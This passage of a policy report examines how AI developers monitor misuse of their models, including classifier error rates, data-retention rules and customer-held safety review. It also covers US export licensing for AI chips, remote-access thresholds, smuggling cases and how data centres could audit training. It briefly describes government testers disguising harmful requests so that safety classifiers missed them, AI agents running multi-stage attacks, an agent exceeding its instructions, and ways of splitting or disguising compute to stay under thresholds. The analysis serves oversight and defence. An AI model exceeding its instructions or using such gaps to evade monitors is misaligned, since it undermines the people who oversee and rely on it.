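Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of misuse they detected. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In the espionage case it reported in November, the attackers got into a small number of their targets. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules.

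Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). In that operation, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

These cases show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not how much it misses, because a laboratory can report only the misuse it has detected and chooses which cases to publish. The number of targets rose from 17 to 30 to 50 across Anthropic's three cases, but the increase could reflect more ambitious attackers, better detection or the choice of examples.

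The 2025 cases also provide little evidence about approved users, because they predate the cyber programmes. No rate of misuse among approved users seems to be public, so the 10 in 10,000 in the example is only an illustration. Stolen logins would raise the true number, because attackers could use vetted accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse attempts involved credentials taken from business customers.

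### How often the filters are wrong

Published error rates are scarce, and the best known come from Anthropic's own tests. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper, reports a test of a model against 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The model resisted 14% of them without classifiers and more than 95% with classifiers. On ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

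These figures are per request, while those in the base-rate example are per person, so the better figures here don't mean that fewer users would be wrongly flagged. If each request had an independent 0.38% chance of being wrongly blocked, a user who made 100 requests a month would have about a 32% chance of at least one wrongful block that month. A laboratory that referred everyone with a single flag to a reviewer would soon be investigating a large share of its customers, so it needs to act on repeated or severe flags instead.

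The paper also dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons, which few customers ask about. Security teams routinely ask about attacks, so a cyber filter probably makes more mistakes on them than on the general public. Anthropic does not say how often it expects wrongful blocks in its cyber programme.

Catch rates are also uncertain because attackers adapt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers in the United States and Britain found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that early versions of the same classifiers missed them. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses and redesigned part of the system because of another. The testers had more help than an outsider would, including direct access to the classifiers' scores, so an ordinary attacker would need longer to find the same gaps. Still,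 a 95% catch rate on known attacks is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of the rate against new ones.

Attackers can also spread the work over time or several accounts, which is the main argument for keeping data.

### Why the cyber programmes keep data, and who is exempt

Many businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer checks each request and then discards it. In June, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models. This didn't affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

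Anthropic's cyber programme goes further and requires data retention from everyone enrolled, including for the Opus and Sonnet models, which businesses outside the programme can use with nothing retained. This is consistent with the programme's design, which removes some of the filters on single requests and so depends more on checks that run afterwards.

Anthropic expected customers to object to its data-retention rule. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success" but was essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic makes a good case for keeping data but a weaker one for keeping it 30 days, because it has argued only for a "meaningful period", as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets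 your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. A patient attacker can wait out any fixed period, and a longer period means storing more confidential text.

OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero retention for eligible API customers on its frontier models. It treats access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its specialised security models, as separate from a customer's retention settings.

Anthropic makes exceptions to its data retention requirement. An organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the cyber programme without retention, as long as the work is internal. Retention is compulsory if the organisation builds a defensive product for its own customers. In September Anthropic gave eligible businesses zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it could offer them another arrangement.

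The exemptions went to customers that could not otherwise use the models, many of them in regulated industries. Large firms usually monitor their own staff, which provides some protection, but their logins are also the most worth stealing. Anthropic says stolen credentials are difficult to detect without watching an account over time, and while an exemption lasts, it can check such a firm's requests only one by one.

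### The privacy objection

A bank's prompts may contain non-public financial information, a law firm's may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may contain safety reports. Strict rules govern who may see such material. Letting Anthropic hold it too means notifying clients and rewriting contracts. A security team's conversations carry a further risk because they describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a month of them would be very valuable to a thief.

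Anthropic replies that its staff cannot browse the data, that it logs every access and that it does not train on business data without permission. Eligible organisations can use their own encryption keys and get records of who accessed their data. These measures protect against careless or dishonest employees, but they don't satisfy a rule that forbids all disclosure to outsiders.

According to Anthropic, most of the businesses it consulted accepted the need for monitoring but found data retention difficult to accept. They wanted their own staff, who were already trained and cleared to handle the material, to do the human review. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since built systems in which software looks for patterns and the developer's staff never see the text.

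### Keeping the data with the customer

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system, customers store prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, instead of leaving them with Anthropic. Customers must keep this data for 30 days. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans it in occasional 15-minute sessions, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

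When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, says it includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The case doesn't include the prompts or answers. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic announced in September that flags would go to the customer, and Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data.

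Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) explains that the customer's staff cannot read the stored safety records directly either, because the software writes them in a protected format. Investigators presumably use the ID numbers to find the same conversations in the company's ordinary logs. The format should make it harder for an employee to edit the records, but whoever controls the storage could probably still delete them.

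OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also looks for patterns across requests. The content stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock it. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem and uses them to decide whether to act. A customer that disagrees can choose to share the conversation in an appeal. OpenAI says its systems discard the data after analysis and keep only these signals. It makes one exception, which predates the system, for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI keeps these for a person to review, even for customers with zero retention, because US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

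| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud account | The customer's machines, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys |
| What the developer's staff learn | That there is an alert, with some details about it | Category and severity |
| Who examines flagged content | The customer's security team | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI |
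| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta for eligible organisations | Rollout under way since September |

Both systems are available only to some customers. Anthropic opened its public beta on 23 November 2026 on its own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. OpenAI's rollout is less well documented. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, dates its start to September. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's product page listed the system as one of two parts of a privacy package for businesses. The other part, Private Inference, is meant to hide prompts from OpenAI even during processing, and was still in a small early test.

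### What customer-held review can miss

If the payroll tester works for an honest firm but attacks the server for private gain, the firm's own security team is the best reviewer. The firm wants to know about the attack, and its team can look up whether the client ordered a test. The same applies if a thief is using the tester's login or an AI agent exceeds its instructions.

If the firm itself is dishonest, the alert goes to the people it concerns, who can report that they investigated and found an authorised test. Anthropic would know that an alert existed and could withdraw the firm's access, but it could not check the explanation against the conversation. Customer-held review is therefore only as reliable as the earlier vetting, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI offer it to eligible organisations rather than everyone.

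OpenAI has the opposite difficulty, since it may have to act on a category and a severity score alone. If its filter were as accurate as the one in the base-rate example, 92% of those signals would concern honest customers. A bank that could not legally share the conversation would struggle to prove its innocence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. OpenAI could reduce the damage by asking customers for an explanation before suspending them.

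Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, the new safeguards cover requests sent through its main API but don't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or hosted agent sessions. Organisations that need confidentiality for these have to arrange it separately.

Customers must also trust software they cannot easily inspect. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes hardware that isolates the data and proves remotely which program is running, so that customers don't have to rely on a written promise. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because developers have to change their filters as attackers adapt, and after each change customers need new proof that the program still reveals only what it should.

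Individual users don't get these privacy protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says that OpenAI's system does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, which never had zero retention. An independent researcher who joins Anthropic's cyber programme on a personal plan has to let Anthropic keep their conversations, including any that describe a flaw the software's maker hasn't fixed.

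## Export licences that limit who may use AI chips and for what

Anthropic and OpenAI can scan approved users' requests because the models run on machines they control. A company that sells chips abroad can't monitor their use this way, so an export licence sets limits on users and purposes before shipment. Afterwards, the seller knows mainly what the buyer reports.

In the United States, exporters of advanced AI chips apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for licences. The application names the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and describes the end use. Officials review applications either under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve, or under "case-by-case review", which has no default answer.

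Licence applications to export advanced AI chips to China used to face a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to approved Chinese customers. In January the Commerce Department issued a rule and a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

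### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the US measure of a chip's speed, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory. By the figures in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the H200 has a TPP of 15,832. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies at 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far over the TPP limit.

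Only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau qualify. Shipments from a third country, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China and Macau, still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese firm might therefore have a better chance of receiving H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Bureau confirmed on 31 May that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they operate.

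To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify a list of conditions. An application without these certifications, or a commitment to supply them before export, faces a presumption of denial.

| Condition | Who attests | Who could check, and against what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough supply for US customers | Exporter | The Bureau, against order books and delivery dates | At application, though the promise covers later shipments |
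| China's share no more than 50% of US shipments | Exporter | The Bureau, against sales and customs records | At application |
| No military or weapons use | Exporter | US officials, if they can learn what the buyer is doing | At application |
| Buyer screens its own customers | Buyer describes its procedures, exporter passes this on | US officials, by visiting or by testing the procedures | At application |
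| List of remote users | Buyer names them, exporter passes this on | The Bureau, against its restricted lists | At application |
| Physical security at the site | Exporter, from the buyer's information | A visitor to the site | At application |
| Chip performance as described | Independent US laboratory | The laboratory, by testing samples | Before each shipment |

The Bureau wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any methods it thought appropriate, but the rule sets no inspection schedule. The Bureau expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each, which cannot include much time for obtaining a Chinese cloud company's customer list.

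### Supply, volume and testing

Under the supply condition, the exporter must show that sales to China would not delay any existing or new order from American customers for any of its advanced chips. The Bureau can check this claim against order books, and American customers whose orders arrive late have good reason to complain.

The exporter must also certify that it isn't diverting factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This is harder to verify because it depends on what the factory would otherwise have made. An exporter with unsold H200s in a warehouse could meet the condition easily, but one ordering a new batch would have to show that the factory could not have used the same production slots for an American customer. The Bureau would need the factory's schedule to check that.

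The volume condition compares two running totals:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to customers in the United States

Both totals cover a single product. The US total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China, a combined TPP of about 4.7 billion. Further US sales would raise the limit. A manufacturer can calculate the limit from its own figures, but a distributor applying for its own licence would need the manufacturer's totals to know how many chips other sellers had already sent to China.

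The cap keeps China's supply of each product below America's, but it doesn't limit the absolute amount of compute China receives. It also doesn't limit the total across products, because each has its own 50% cap.

Testing is the only condition whose evidence comes from someone other than the exporter or buyer. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no stake in any party to the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a sample from each batch and confirms the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of the links between chips. The Bureau can drop a laboratory at any time for any reason.

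These tests would detect a faster chip exported as an H200. The measurements listed in the rule all concern performance and don't show what the buyer will do with the chip, although the Bureau's press release described the tests as checks of "performance and security".

### Conditions on the buyer

The licences bar use of the chips for military or military-intelligence work, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Organisations on the Entity List may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The exporter confirms that these conditions are met, although it sees little beyond the customer's paperwork and delivery address. Export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so an exporter that ignored obvious warning signs could still be liable.

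For remote access, the rule requires the exporter to send the Bureau the buyer's description of how it screens its own customers, and a list of intended remote users that are in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The Bureau can compare the names with intelligence that the exporter doesn't have. But a Chinese cloud company's customers keep changing, and the rule sets no date for updating the list. The Bureau could require updates as a condition of an individual licence.

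Another condition applies if the buyer rents out the chips. The exporter must then verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese laboratory that rented H200s from publishing its model's weights, as many Chinese laboratories do. The condition would not apply to a laboratory that bought the chips only for its own use.

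Publishing weights is easy to detect because the download page is public. A private transfer from a commercial laboratory to a military institute, which is the most important kind for the condition to prevent, would leave no public trace.

American officials also have limited means of checking the buyer's statements in person, because they can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's agreement. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government blocks a visit for 60 days, the Bureau can begin moving the company to its Unverified List, which makes trade with the company harder. After a further 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List. This gives the company a reason to press for the visit, but being listed over a missing inspection doesn't show whether the company misused anything.

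### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The May guidance left open whether a Chinese company needed to receive the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers who could not buy the chips. Some chips probably also went on to China, but renting looked legal. The Bureau's 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, without stating whether this included renting.

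The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its answer on 15 November 2026 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date and 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

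An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, covered companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of access. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. No licence exceptions apply, and the Bureau reviews applications case by case.

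### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. An H100 peaks at about 494.75 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

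2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832 in both cases. The H200 has the same TPP. It has more and faster memory than the H100 and runs some large models faster, but the two chips count the same under the November threshold.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, and each H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832. A data centre could provide 757 of them to covered companies without reaching the threshold of 12,000,000 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96), and the 758th would take it over. The number is much smaller for newer chips. The National Law Review estimates that 334 B200s, 223 B300s or five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system would exceed the threshold.

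If a program reaches 35% of a chip's peak speed, as assumed in the protein example, 757 H100s would perform about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is a little below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, which the chips would pass after about 14 months. A covered company can therefore do substantial training below the threshold, given enough time.

The threshold limits the number of chips available at one time, regardless of how long a customer uses them. A company renting 2,000 H100s for a week would exceed it with 336,000 chip-hours of use, while a company renting 757 for a year would stay under it with 6.6 million. Counting installed chips is simpler than adding up hours, but chip-hours would be a better measure of what a customer can build.

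Some 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. In guidance issued in May 2025, the Bureau told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. One megawatt is hard to notice in a large data centre's electricity bill, so the Bureau depends on exporters and operators to find out who the customers are.

### What exporters and data centres have to do

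An exporter must now have records showing how a foreign data centre that buys its chips checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The presumption addresses a common weakness of know-your-customer rules by preventing sellers from protecting themselves by asking no questions. However, a data centre with poor records may find it hard to buy chips even if all its customers are harmless.

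Even when no licence is necessary, the exporter must warn the recipient that using the chips for restricted access later would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The recipient is then responsible for getting the licence. If a data centre in Jakarta starts with only Indonesian customers and later rents 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese firm, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved.

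Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau had been more lenient in May, when it told bona fide operators that, until further notice, they didn't have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

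The threshold covers single sites and "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share workloads and data as one system, including over digital links. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting 2,000 chips among three connected buildings. As with Egan and Heim's threshold, a customer could still split its work among unconnected operators. It could rent 7,000 chips, 700 from each of ten operators, without taking any of them over the limit. Training one model across all ten would be slow and awkward, and linking them might bring them under the definition, but the customer could easily run separate jobs on each.

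The word "for" extends the rule to intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Suppose a Singaporean start-up with Singaporean owners rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. It would pass every check on its identity and ownership, so the data centre would have to find out about the client some other way, such as by asking to see the contract.

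Under one purpose-based exemption, an exporter needs no licence if the data centre provides the covered companies with compute only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks items such as products or videos for users, and the exporter reports the arrangement to the Bureau. The system must do nothing else and may not generate new content. Compliance is hard to confirm from outside the machine because some modern recommenders use the same type of neural network as language models, so an operator would mostly have to rely on its customer's assurances.

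The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end user is, because the government sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report names the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The Bureau would know from these reports where the chips were meant to go, but it would need a visit or other evidence to confirm that they stayed there.

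The threshold on remote access applies to foreign data centres, including American-owned ones, but not to data centres in the United States. Chips installed in the United States have never been exported, so the new control doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 5,000 H100s in Virginia. In 2024 the Bureau proposed customer checks for American cloud companies that would have covered data centres in the United States, but they never took effect.

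### The older control and the dispute over authority

The Bureau also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says the rule always required exporters to have a licence to ship chips to a data centre if a covered company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it used more than half of the total compute. The Bureau advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

An operator has to check both tests because each covers arrangements the other misses. A Malaysian data centre with 600 H100s, all rented to one Chinese firm, is below 12,000,000 TPP, but the older control applies because the firm is the exclusive user. A centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 20,000 to the same firm passes the 50% test, but the rented chips total 26 times the new threshold.

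Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The Bureau had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the Bureau had argued for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. A company facing penalties for renting out chips in 2024 could reasonably argue that it could not have been expected to know this was illegal.

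The Bureau's case is stronger for new shipments, because it has clear authority over chip exports and may consider what the recipient will do with the chips. Its case is weaker when it requires a foreign company that already owns its chips to get a licence before serving a customer. Commerce described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

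### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security had published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 allies and partners could buy freely, and applications from many other countries would get a presumption of approval up to a national cap. Small buyers outside the most restricted countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

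The rule also had a scheme for trusted data-centre companies. An American or allied company with "universal" status could build abroad without separate licences if it kept at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Another control covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce any of these rules. The November rule removed the country tiers, the weights control, the small-buyer allowance and the data-centre scheme. It kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the rule that extends US controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology.

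The new threshold is less than half the old small-buyer allowance, but the two count different things. The Diffusion Rule counted the chips each buyer received in a year, whoever used them. The November rule counts the chips that covered companies can use at a data centre, so a centre in Dubai or Warsaw with no Chinese customers could have 100,000 chips and never reach the threshold. National caps were easier to check because officials could add up shipments. The new approach interferes less with ordinary buyers, but officials need to know who rents the chips.

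### Smuggling and checks abroad

Licence conditions don't bind people who never apply for a licence. In the clearest proven case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Justice Department. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their destination. More than $50 million of the money came from China. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, seven times the November threshold.

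Prosecutors have made further allegations:

- In the same investigation, they accused two other men of helping to move chips to China. One allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.
- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with sending 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia, and with planning further shipments through Thailand.
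- In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and those involved set up thousands of dummy machines to deceive auditors.

These three items are allegations that prosecutors made when they announced the charges, and an indictment is not proof. If the dummy servers existed, an inspector who only counted boxes would have reported that everything was in place. To catch the substitution, someone would have had to switch the machines on or compare their serial numbers with the sales records.

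The Bureau checks recipients abroad through its export control officers, who numbered roughly a dozen in 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that year that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who inspected two sites a week would visit about 100 a year, while also being responsible for every other kind of controlled export in the region, from aircraft parts to chemicals. A visit can establish whether the chips are in the building, but finding out who is using them remotely takes customer records and some understanding of how a data centre works.

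Other governments could do some of this work. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may impose import restrictions or Entity List designations on countries that tolerate evasion. It also reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing Malaysian customs records with exporters' reports could reveal missing chips much more cheaply than visits. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would use technical checks on a chip's location.

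### Assurances from the Gulf

Chip sales to the Gulf depend more on promises from governments and a few large companies. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership in May 2025, the White House said that the UAE had committed to align its national security regulations more closely with America's, including strong protections against diversion. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

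In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not detail them. If each GB300 counts as one B300 processor, with a TPP of about 54,000, each company's allowance is 1.9 billion TPP, or 157 times the November threshold.

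A third arrangement keeps an American company in charge. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences to send chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s to the UAE, on top of the equivalent of 21,500 already there. Microsoft operates its own data centres, so it knows its customers and can cut them off, and it has a large American business to lose if it breaks the licence terms.

The UAE arrangement differs from the January rule for China mainly in that the host government has made commitments of its own. Under the China rule, a buyer's statements reach the Bureau through the exporter, and the Chinese government has not committed to help check them. Because the UAE wants more chips, the United States can withhold future shipments if inspectors are turned away, though this leverage weakens once the UAE has the chips it needs. The UAE's published commitment on investment is also much easier to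 check than the one on diversion, because anyone can see whether a data centre in Texas has been built.

The November rule seems to continue this approach. Holland & Knight reports that chips going to the UAE now need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. The data-centre scheme that the rule abolished was similar. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, data centres in specified countries could meet strict security requirements in advance, and American exporters could then ship to them under a general authorisation. Checking a few large sites thoroughly is a sensible use of a small staff, as long as the checks continue after approval.

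### Conditional sale or outright denial

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, defended the January rule by arguing that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their software for them, which makes switching to a Chinese supplier more expensive. A licensed sale also gives the Bureau a record of the buyer, the quantity and the intended users, which it doesn't get from smuggled chips or unlicensed rentals.

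Opponents of all such sales start from the aims of the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes these as restricting China's access to advanced chips and the ability to make them, and curtailing its access to related AI applications. On this view, the conditions in the January rule protect the wrong things. The supply, volume and testing conditions are fairly easy to check, but they mainly ensure that American customers come first and that nobody ships a faster chip. Only the ban on military use addresses the danger, and it relies on the buyer's word.

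Even perfect compliance with a licence might do little to limit the Chinese military's access to AI chips. If a Chinese online retailer buys 10,000 H200s and uses all of them for product recommendations, it no longer needs the Chinese-made chips it would otherwise have bought, and a military laboratory can have those instead. Inspectors would find no breach, because the retailer would have complied with its licence.

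The effect of a sale therefore depends largely on what Chinese buyers could get without it. If domestic manufacturers can soon supply comparable chips in quantity, a refusal costs American companies revenue and delays China only briefly. If domestic supply stays short, every H200 adds to the total computing power available for all purposes, and conditions on the first user make little difference. The 50% cap matters more in the second case, though a fixed ceiling in TPP would limit the added computing power more directly than a share of American sales.

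The January and November rules also do not fit together well. Chips delivered to Shanghai cannot be recalled, whereas a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese tenant. Yet the United States offered case-by-case review for the sale and tightened the rules on the rental. The government may reply that the licensed sale is visible and the rental was not, and that the November rule also allows case-by-case licences. These are fair reasons to require reports on rentals, but poor reasons to treat sales as safer, since sales are harder to reverse.

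Few chips are currently being exported through the January route, and Nvidia has said that its licensed H200 sales to China have stopped. Congress may also have a larger role in future decisions through the AI Overwatch Act, which is part of the pending annual defence bill. As introduced, the act would give two congressional committees 30 days to review licences for advanced chips to China and other adversaries and a chance to block them, much as Congress can already do with major arms sales. The committees would see the exporter's certifications before the chips left the country, but they would be no better able than the Bureau to find out what the buyer did afterwards.

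## Monitoring and auditing work in data centres

Under the November 2026 export rule, a foreign data centre has to find out who rents its chips. An operator can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer runs, and operators generally promise not to look at customers' code or data. But they keep other records, mainly for billing and maintenance, that give some information about the work.

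An auditor can ask whether the recipient did the work it declared, whether it did anything else, and whether the work was for the stated purpose. Suppose the protein group from the earlier example used 420,000 of its 500,000 chip-hours to train its heart-disease model and the other 80,000 to train a language model. It did the declared work, but also something else. If it had spent all 500,000 chip-hours on the heart-disease model and later used that model to study toxins, an audit of the data centre would have found nothing wrong.

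### What a compute provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues, sorts a provider's data by how easily a customer could disguise it. It draws on published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Signal | What it suggests | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours used | The largest job the customer could have run | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
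| Power draw and traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Yes, to keep the service running | Yes, probably by running more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The kind of job and the number of operations | Some do | Yes, probably by running more slowly |
| Code, data and settings | The work itself | No, by design | Does not arise |

The provider can calculate an upper limit on the compute used from billing records alone, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours billed and by each chip's peak speed. For the protein group, this gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the earlier estimate, which assumed the chips reached only 35% of peak speed. Counters inside the chips and measurements of memory traffic can narrow the range. The total still includes failed runs and tests, so it remains an upper limit for any single model.

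Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer can stay under a limit on total operations at each of two providers by training part of a model with one and finishing it with the other. It still needs many chips at once to finish in a reasonable time, and each provider can see that.

### Telling training from inference

When thousands of chips train one model, each processes a share of the examples, and then they exchange results so that all make the same change to the weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle repeats about once a second and that the chips draw roughly 30% less power while they exchange results. Inference has no cycle shared across the whole cluster, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and a few chips can answer each one.

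A very large training run should keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues suggest a process in which the provider ignores every customer without enough chips to train a leading model. It asks the others to declare what they are running and compares their declarations with the output of a classifier trained on jobs of known type. Staff investigate cases where the classifier's result is uncertain.

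Identifying what customers are running is probably harder than earlier research suggested. A classifier trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Because of the base-rate problem, even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider reports each flagged job to a regulator.

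### Experiments with disguised training

Three studies from 2026 tested the harder case, in which someone disguises training as other work. They took measurements at different distances from the chip. An auditor who measures from further away doesn't have to trust the operator as much but gets a weaker signal.

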